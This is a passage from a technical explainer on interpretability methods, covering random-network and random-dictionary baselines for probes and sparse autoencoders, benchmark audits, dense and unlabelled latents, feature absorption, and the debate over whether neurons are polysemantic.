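If the trained network were just another random one, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random versions. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the trained network itself and keeps the p-value above zero. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 random versions and 1/101, or 0.0099, with 100.

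Applying the test to every latent separately takes a lot of compute. Correcting for 73,728 latents would require each p-value to fall below about 0.0000007, which would take roughly 1.5 million random networks. A researcher can use much less compute by letting T be the score of the *best* latent and comparing it with the score of the best latent in each random network. The null baseline then includes the same search for the best latent, so 20 or 100 random networks are enough.

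The authors tried the test on three probing tasks, each time with 100 random networks:

- *Sentiment in BERT.* Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but on no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random networks.
- *Parts of speech in BERT.* Again every layer looked good against a simple baseline. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less.
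- *Locations of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model.* Here the random versions kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the model's input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers the difference was far larger than chance would produce.

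Despite the sentiment result, BERT may encode more about sentiment than a random network does. Each probe weighed 768 activations and was trained on only about 900 sentences, so it may have been too noisy to reveal a moderate difference, and the later layers did show a rising trend. The result does undermine the usual argument, which compares a probe's performance with guessing and attributes the whole difference to the network.

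### Which question each baseline answers

"Better than random" can mean several things, depending on what the researcher randomises.

| Baseline | What the researcher randomises | What a match has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which passages count as containing the concept | Luck, including luck from searching many features |
| Control task | The label of each word, which then stays fixed | The probe's ability to memorise words |
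| Random directions | The feature | Other directions in the same trained layer |
| Untrained network | Nothing further: the weights are those from before training | The text and the network's design |
| Re-randomised weights | The weights, at the same scale as the trained ones | The text and the design, with activations of more realistic size |
| Noise inputs | The embedding of every word, each time it occurs | The analysis itself |
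| Random dictionary | The SAE's directions, its activation rule or both | A large collection of arbitrary latents |

Shuffled labels require the least compute of these baselines, because the researcher can reuse the recorded activations. They would have exposed the false positive in the dead salmon study, but they would not have flagged the probe on random BERT, because that probe had found a real relationship between activations and sentiment.

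John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to help detect probes that memorise. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, for example 1 for "dog", 0 for "invoice" and 1 for "Tuesday". Because the labels don't correspond to any concept, a probe can do well only by learning them word by word. A probe that scores 95% at identifying words for pets and 93% on the control task may have done little more than memorise a list of animals. If it scores 60% on the control task, memorisation is a much weaker explanation.

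Random directions are a good baseline for claims about single neurons. Network Dissection's rotated units and the random directions in BERT were baselines of this kind, and Goodfire's neuron labels still need one. Such a baseline is nearly pointless for a linear probe, because the probe can undo a rotation by choosing different weights.

A latent that activates only on the word "dog" would easily beat the shuffled-label and noise-input baselines. But an SAE trained on a random network could contain the same latent, since the word is in the input. The latent is therefore evidence that the activations carry the word "dog", but not that training gave the model a concept of dogs. No baseline in the table tests whether the model uses the latent; testing that requires an intervention.

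### Language models with random weights

Automated labels run into the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and three colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", before any training
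- a model with every weight matrix redrawn as random noise with the mean and variance of the trained one (shuffling the trained values, as in InterPLM's control, serves much the same purpose)
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each latent and then performed the fuzzing test, and the researchers scored its results by AUC.

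On Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results, as did changing the size and sparsity of the dictionary. A comparison of 100 latents is fairly coarse, though. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents, two averages can differ by about 0.04 through sampling alone.

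The noise control makes the overlap informative because it shows that the labelling method doesn't give everything a high score. Unlike the control, the random networks responded consistently to each word.

One latent from a fully random model responded to the token "Stark". Its highest activations were in passages about the Starkville symphony orchestra, a lighting designer at Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark, but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another latent responded to "lat", as in "latimes" and the surname Dovlatov. Its label described nouns and adjectives found in various contexts, which would fit almost any passage.

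#### A measure that does separate them

Heap and colleagues expected the latents to differ in kind, so they also measured how many different tokens activate each one. They took a latent's top passages, added up its activation on each token, and divided by the total to get shares pₜ. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

The "Stark" latent has an entropy of zero, because all its activation is on one token. A pets latent that activated equally on "dog", "cat", "hamster" and "rabbit" would have an entropy of 2 bits.

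In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond less to particular words, while in the random models it tended to stay low. The noise control had the highest entropy because its latents did not respond consistently to any word.

Entropy alone is therefore a poor measure of how abstract a latent is. A latent that responds to unrelated words at random has high entropy. One that responds to "bank" only when the text is about money has zero entropy, even though it must use the context. The label score helps with the first problem, because in the random models, latents that responded to more tokens usually had worse label scores. Only the trained models had latents that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate labels. Averaging the label scores had hidden this difference between trained and random networks.

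#### Is this a failure of SAEs?

One could reply that the SAEs were right. A passage contains only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary, so text is already sparse before any network processes it. Suppose that the activations are x = Dz, where z records which few items are present and D gives each item its direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, and only the directions are new. An SAE could recover "trainers" or "papers" from these activations, and both labels would be correct.

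Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may be faithfully describing the simple things a random network does. They also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more.

The objection also predicts that a random network should do badly when the concept isn't visible in any single token. Heap and colleagues describe work by Adam Karvonen and others on chess models, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A knight fork depends on the position of several pieces, so it can't be identified from any single move in the record. Similarly, InterPLM's shuffled protein model produced latents for individual amino acids but none for the larger structures on its concept list.

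In 2023, Anthropic's researchers found that label scores did distinguish a trained one-layer language model from a random one, another contrary result that is harder to explain this way. Model size may be part of the reason, since Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models.

### Toy data with known features

Researchers can also randomise the SAE and leave the language model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a test on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

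They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and summed about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE under ideal settings, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. To measure reconstruction, they used explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. They measured recovery by the cosine between each true feature and the closest latent, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

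When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

The researchers then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. The four SAEs now each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%.

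These percentages give every feature equal weight, whether it occurs once in 16 examples or once in 300,000. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. At the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 7–9% account for 50–59% of all the times that any feature is active. The three weaker SAEs therefore captured much more of the feature activity than "7–9%" suggests. This is little help to a safety researcher, because a feature for planning a deception would presumably be rare.

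The toy data have one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model typically had one active latent for every 14. This crowding should make the toy features harder to find, but they also occur independently of one another, which should make them easier to find. On a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, and the others again reconstructed the data well but recovered features poorly.

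### SAEs with frozen parts

An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent activates, and a decoder, which holds the directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, while keeping one part random:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change.
- The *frozen encoder* has random activation patterns. Training can adjust only the activation threshold and the directions.
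- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts from random directions, each of which may move as long as its cosine with its starting point stays at 0.8 or more.

They compared these with a fully trained SAE on four measures. Two were explained variance and the automated labelling score. For probing, they measured how accurately a classifier could detect a concept using only the one latent (or five latents) that best separated passages with the concept from those without it. For causal editing, they replaced latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still reporting that people there speak French.

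The abstract concludes that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The detailed results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs, are less even:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
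| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline achieved both of the scores reported in the abstract. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

The editing score averages success at changing the country with success at leaving everything else alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, the soft-frozen decoder 0.23, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every version, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, which mostly shows that the test wasn't working there.

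The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88 on labels, close to the trained SAE's 0.90. Only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 with the frozen encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested for significant differences between the fully trained SAE and five frozen versions, using two kinds of SAE and three model layers, for 30 comparisons per measure. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on causal editing. Tests with only three runs per version miss many real differences, so it is too strong to say that the frozen versions "match" the fully trained SAE.

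#### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, and it is also the least random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction a is almost at right angles to any particular feature f. Training can turn it into

d = 0.8a + 0.6f

which still has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point but now has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.10. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the directions it needs.

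Korznikov and colleagues argue that a starting direction can't closely match a given feature by luck. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37° of any starting direction is less than one in 10³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but some starting direction will always partly match the feature.

The researchers' follow-up supports them better. They tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which lets a direction turn by at most 18° and reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with the feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial alignment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers designed this baseline after noticing that an ordinary SAE reached most of its final explained variance within the first 5% of training, when most of its directions had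 barely moved.

A more basic problem is that both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn. The encoder alone determines when a latent activates, and label scores and probing depend only on those activations. A latent with a random decoder direction can still learn to activate on pets, and its label would then deserve a high score. For these two measures, the relevant null baseline is the frozen encoder, which did clearly worse than the trained SAE.

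Researchers have often presented a probing accuracy of 0.70 or a handful of well-labelled latents as proof that an SAE found the model's own features, but partly random SAEs can produce both. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure.

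### A fully random SAE

The gap is clearer when every part of the SAE is random. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, which he had helped build. He made two damaged copies of a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the directions among the latents. The other had random weights throughout and a threshold chosen to keep the same number of latents active as in the original.

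| Test | Original | Shuffled directions | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE scored lower on all six tests. On probing and labelling, the difference was many times larger than the variation between repeated runs. In the shuffled copy, every latent had the wrong direction and the results did not change, which confirms that these tests do not depend on the directions.

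The random SAE still scored 0.74 on probing, and Chanin warns that a casual reader could mistake this for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE. A probing score of 0.80 is well above chance (0.50), but on the standard version of this test it would be less than halfway from the random SAE's score to the original SAE's.

The audit also suggests that the gap between the label scores of 0.88 and 0.90 in Korznikov and colleagues' study could be noise. Each score came from one run with 200 latents. When Chanin repeated his own labelling test with 200 latents, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so two identical SAEs would often differ by 0.01 or 0.02. A gap that small can't establish that the trained SAE is better, or that the two are equal.

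#### Tests that pass the null and still mislead

A test can be bad even if random SAEs score near zero on it. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one profession and checks that only that profession's classifier gets worse. The fully random SAE scored almost zero on both tests.

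Chanin also ran spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation on SAEs saved at many points during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on. He then used artificial data to build a perfect SAE, with exactly the true directions and activations. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked this SAE below 11 of 35 ordinary trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. Chanin advises against using either test.

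A researcher therefore needs to know how a test performs on both a very good SAE and a random one. Probing passed both checks but couldn't separate good SAEs from better ones. On the artificial data, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 when the classifier could use 16 latents, even though the average cosine between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs for a real model, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

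### Counting the features that beat the baseline

Averages can hide a minority of latents that a random SAE would never produce. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) counted such latents directly in *RumiFold*. They taught Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The resulting model, RumiFold, stores a set of values for each amino acid while it processes a protein, and later uses them to answer questions about what the protein does. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on these values.

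They compared the latents with annotations for 100,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, the database that InterPLM used. Their list had 562 concepts for single amino acids or short stretches and 8,714 for whole proteins, giving about 152 million latent-concept pairs. To receive a label, a latent had to predict the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Under this rule, 13.7% of the latents received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

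Under this rule, the untrained dictionary is almost certain to score low, since it has to beat a dictionary like itself. The comparison isn't circular, because the trained latents would also have passed about 1% of the time if training had added nothing. The 1.1% estimates how often a latent passes by accident, and it suggests that about 8% of the labels (1.1 out of 13.7) could be accidents. An average label score provides no such estimate.

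However, the baseline tests the SAE's training, not RumiFold's. RumiFold receives each protein as a list of numbers from another network, ESM-C, and Lu and colleagues also trained an SAE on those numbers. That SAE had more labelled latents (21.3%) than the one trained on RumiFold. Judged by this figure alone, RumiFold would seem to have lost biological information.

Most of the labelled latents in the ESM-C input detect families of proteins, many of them presumably overlapping. The researchers therefore also counted how many concepts had a latent of their own, both before and after they trained RumiFold on the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for protein functions:

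| SAE trained on | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold, before Gene Ontology training | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold, after Gene Ontology training | 64 | 35 | 19 |

Here RumiFold is ahead in every column, even before the Gene Ontology training. This is better evidence that RumiFold's own training added something, because it compares the model with its input. But some of the gain may come from other training on protein function that the model had already received by then, rather than from learning to fold. The active-site counts are small, and SAEs retrained from a different random start can differ a lot, so training several SAEs for each row would show whether a difference of six concepts is stable. Lu and colleagues note that they neither removed nor added any of these latents, so the labels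 describe when a latent activates but don't show whether RumiFold uses it.

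## Features that fit no label

More than 86% of RumiFold's latents received no label. In InterPLM, at least three quarters of the latents in every layer matched none of the 433 concepts. Such features could be noise or the most interesting things in the network, and a low match score doesn't show which.

For a set of features, a concept list C, a match score s and a threshold τ, the unlabelled remainder is every feature f whose best score falls short:

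max s(f, c) < τ, taken over all concepts c in C

If a language model writes the labels, the features that fit no label are those whose labels fail their test. This group therefore depends on the analysis as well as the network. Lowering Network Dissection's threshold from 0.04 to 0.01 would shrink the group without changing the network. The group also excludes features whose wrong labels passed the test, like the neuron that responds to open water but matched "boat".

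### Why a feature may have no label

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is missing from the list | A latent for loneliness, compared with a list of objects | One person describes the latent in words. Another uses only that description to predict its activations on new inputs. |
| The output defines the feature | A latent that makes words starting with R more likely | Change its activation and record which words become more likely. This effect is easy to describe, while its inputs are not. |
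| It is one piece of a concept | A latent for capitalised words starting with A | Combine it with related latents. Together they match the concept much better than any of them alone. |
| The dictionary created it | A latent that appears in one training run only | Retrain the SAE several times and remove the latent's direction from the model. It doesn't come back, and removing it does no more than removing a random direction. |
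| People have no word for it | A pattern in chess positions that no player has named | People learn from examples to predict new cases, but can't write a description that lets others do so. |

Several causes can apply at once, and some of the tests are weaker than they look. A rare but real feature may also fail to return when a researcher retrains the SAE. On artificial data with known features, most SAEs recovered little besides the most common ones, so the test for dictionary artefacts also includes an intervention. The line between a missing concept and one without a word is blurry, since a thirty-word description can stand in for a word. Such a description is good enough if someone else can use it to make correct predictions.

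### Latents that are active too often

An SAE should keep most of its latents inactive on most inputs, yet some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Few ordinary concepts occur that often, so these dense latents are hard to label from the examples that activate them. Many researchers suspected they were a side effect of training, and some added penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure had created the dense latents, it should have created new ones, but almost none appeared. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE did learn dense latents.

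So dense latents reflect something in the activations. The control could have been stricter, though. Directions that are active so often probably carry more of the variation than the same number of ordinary ones, so the two deletions may have removed very different amounts of it.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along one line. Anyone who labels the two separately will miss that they measure a single quantity.

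Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents into six types, each with its own test:

| Type | What the latent does | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Tracks the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | Marks a topic that differs from text to text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the predicted way |
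| Nullspace | Reads directions with almost no direct effect on the next word | More than 0.2 of its encoder weight lies in the 10 weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | Raises or lowers the chance of tokens with the same first letter | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens |
| Meaningful-word | Responds to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | Follows the direction in which activations vary most | Cosine above 0.75 |

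Alphabet latents are a clear case of features defined by their output. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most start with R. The passages that activate it most strongly would look random, because a word starting with R can follow almost anything. In layer 25, one of the last, alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents.

Nullspace latents account for another 40% in that layer. The words they promote make no sense either. But removing one pair of them had a far larger effect than removing randomly chosen latents on how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words. The pair seems to help regulate the model's confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no such effect, so their role is still unknown.

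The context-binding latents are the hardest to label. In one text, a latent from layer 12 was active on facts about casinos while its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. A language model wrote labels as specific as the band Greta Van Fleet when its examples came from a single text, but as vague as lists of related items when they came from different texts.

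Steering with this pair moved the model's writing towards the topic each latent had marked in that text. A judge found the result unclear in 4% of cases when comparing the new writing with examples from the same text, and in 71% when comparing it with examples from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the latents mark whichever topic is current, but they can't rule out that the latents mark one abstract property that people find hard to describe.

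The six types together account for less than half of the dense latents across the model. The researchers chose the cutoffs as reasonable values for a chart, and it would help to know how many random directions pass them. That comparison matters more for an AUC of 0.75 than for the alphabet latents, where it hardly matters because 90 tokens out of 100 wouldn't share a first letter by luck.

### What no latent captures

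Even if every latent in an SAE had a correct label, the labels would not cover everything in the activation x, because the SAE's reconstruction x̂ never equals x. No latent represents the difference between them, so searching the dictionary can't reveal anything stored in that difference.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether this error has structure. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation, using 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. Predicting only the error's size was easier, with 70% to 95% of the variance in size explained. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

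An SAE that has not learned a direction for pets would produce this pattern. Every passage about pets would leave an error along the missing direction, and a linear map could predict that error. Engels and colleagues therefore think that the predictable part of the error contains features that a bigger SAE could still learn, and this part shrank as the SAEs grew.

In the middle layers, the unpredictable part of the SAE error stayed about the same share of the activations across SAEs of very different sizes, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. New SAEs trained on this part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than those trained on the predictable part. Leaving the unpredictable part out still damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

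It is still unclear what makes up the unpredictable part of an SAE's error. It may contain features that aren't single directions, or the SAE may assign the wrong activations to directions it already has. Engels and colleagues tested the second possibility by computing the activations with a slower method. The unpredictable part shrank only slightly, which suggests that poorly chosen activations are not the main cause. A linear map can predict the rest of the error, but that doesn't show which concepts the SAE has missed.

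### Words that start with A

A small SAE may have one latent for words starting with A where a larger SAE has several, such as one for capitalised words and others for words starting with "an" or "ar". This is called feature splitting. Sun and colleagues saw something similar among their alphabet latents. Some affected tokens starting with B in general, and others affected only those starting with "br".

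Splitting a feature across several latents lowers match scores even if the model has not changed. If three latents cover 40%, 35% and 20% of the A-words without overlapping, none has an IoU above 0.4 with "starts with A", but together they cover 95% of the A-words. At a threshold of 0.5, a researcher who tests latents only one at a time would leave all three unlabelled.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes absorption, which is harder to spot. The general latent remains, but it stays inactive on certain words that start with A, perhaps including "Asia", because more specific latents represent the first letter instead.

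The sparsity penalty explains why. Let a be the model's direction for "starts with A" and s its direction for "Asia", both of length one and at right angles. On the word "Asia", the activation is a + s. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two active latents, with a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. It could instead learn a single latent with the direction

(a + s)/√2

and activate it at √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is lower. "Asia" always starts with A, so the SAE never needs the "Asia" direction without the other one. Training therefore favours a "starts with A" latent with a hole in it.

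The latent's top examples won't include the A-words on which it is inactive. A researcher can collect those words separately and train a probe for the first letter. If the probe also fails on them, the model may not represent the letter there. If the probe succeeds, and the latents for those words point partly along the direction a (cosine 0.71 in this example), the SAE is responsible for the latent's inactivity.

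### Do stable features exist?

If features split and get absorbed, and fewer than half of an SAE's latents return after retraining, there may be no correct dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that there is one, and that SAEs recover it bit by bit.

If each activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a very large set, and enough different combinations of features occur, then the set can be proved essentially unique. Any other exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K features at a time, and a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K.

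Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second invented word, "nosidewalk". At that point, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been simpler. A limited dictionary therefore tends to contain the basic features, which they call atoms, and they prove that a good SAE recovers the most common atoms first.

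The theory makes three predictions, which they tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers:

- *Features found by small SAEs should persist in larger ones.* About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes.
- *SAEs trained on different texts should share features.* Between 26% and 59% were shared, depending on the pair of datasets. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the main directions of variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
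- *A general feature that splits should return in a big enough SAE.* The researchers tested this on word prefixes, places and species. At every level of these hierarchies, recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes, and some general features did get worse before they came back.

The last result is the most surprising, because the usual view is that features only become narrower as SAEs grow. Given this result, researchers can try looking for a broader version of a latent in a much larger SAE before giving up on it.

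The theory can also explain part of the instability. If every SAE finds the common atoms but has room for only some of the rare ones, two training runs will agree on the common atoms and differ on which rare ones they include. That fits the finding by Barez and colleagues that frequent latents tend to return. Anyone studying rare behaviour has less reason to expect the relevant latents to reappear in another run.

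But features that two SAEs share may come from the text rather than the model. Both SAEs could have a tennis latent simply because articles about tennis are common, and Heap and colleagues found many well-labelled latents in networks with random weights. Running the same comparison on untrained embedding models would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone. The theory also assumes that activations are exactly a sum of a few directions. Engels and colleagues found an error that they could neither predict nor shrink, which is what one would expect if that assumption is false, although they studied different models and an imperfect SAE could also leave such an error.

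### The cat and car neuron

One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) uses it to illustrate why neurons are a poor unit for human understanding. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that features have to share neurons. People often confuse the two terms, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, but polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one theory of its cause.

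Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped find one of the original examples of superposition, now thinks the theory was wrong. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most apparently tangled neurons have a logic that researchers missed. He believes the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

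His general explanation is that during training, neurons come to detect new patterns related to those they already detect. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might well call it incoherent.

#### Confirmation bias in the other direction

This may be true, but such explanations are easy to find after the fact because almost any two things have something in common. For example, Goodfire's companion paper lists a Colorado neuron that sometimes responds to tornadoes. The words "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", and Colorado has plenty of tornadoes. Either fact could make the neuron look coherent, but neither explanation predicts anything yet.

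If the neuron detects V shapes, shirt collars and open books seen from the end should activate it, while a cat or car with the V hidden should not. The test images have to be new, and researchers should decide beforehand how strong a response counts as activation.

For claims about many neurons, a better check is to create fake ones. A researcher could mix the top examples from two randomly chosen neurons and ask judges to find a common thread, without telling them which sets are fake. Say that they find one for 60% of the fakes and 90% of the real neurons. If q is the share of real neurons that are truly coherent, and judges always recognise those, then

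0.9 = q + 0.6(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.75.

Someone could also test the account of growth by writing down what a neuron does halfway through training, then choosing its next offshoot from a list that includes decoys. Anyone who already knows about "diy" could reasonably guess "do it yourself".

#### What supports the essay

Cammarata's best evidence doesn't depend on finding a common thread. He changed InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data, and reports that the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. If the network had mixed its features because it had too few neurons, this change should not have helped. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that responded to more unrelated things. Someone with a stake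 in the answer still judged which neurons were "interpretable", so blind raters would make both results more convincing.

Cammarata's figures for language models are less certain. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

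How the researcher checked the exceptions is a bigger concern. The jobs his tool had called unrelated nearly always turned out to be related when he looked closely. A Titanic neuron, for example, was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. He may be right about each of them. But if only the apparent failures get a second look, the score can only go up. An equally close look at the neurons that passed might find some unrelated jobs.

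Other researchers have found partial support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents, although a sparse description may not be meaningful. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, but this doesn't rule out a neuron that adds cats on one occasion and cars on another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons, mainly because she thinks overlapping features would interfere too much. But she expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared set of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

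In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues try to avoid deciding what counts as one concept. They group a neuron's activations according to which neurons drive it and which neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Because the groups come from the network's connections, researchers have less room to invent a convincing interpretation, though someone still has to name each group. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

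#### Published doubts

Critics mostly object to how far the claims go. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

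testingthewaters proposes a simple minimum for any explanation of this kind, which is that it should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. inneratom-ai found another practical problem. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one had a clear label, nobody could read them all. In late November 2026, the group announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

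### Chess concepts without names

A shared V shape is at least easy to describe once somebody has noticed it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that strong chess players might not have. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

To find candidate concepts, researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero selected with worse ones it had explored, and searched for directions in its activations that separated the two. The directions had no names, but each came with a set of positions that illustrated it.

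The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. To test novelty, they recorded AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on games between humans, and extracted the main directions of variation from each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than the same number of directions from human games. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on the example positions and checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions.

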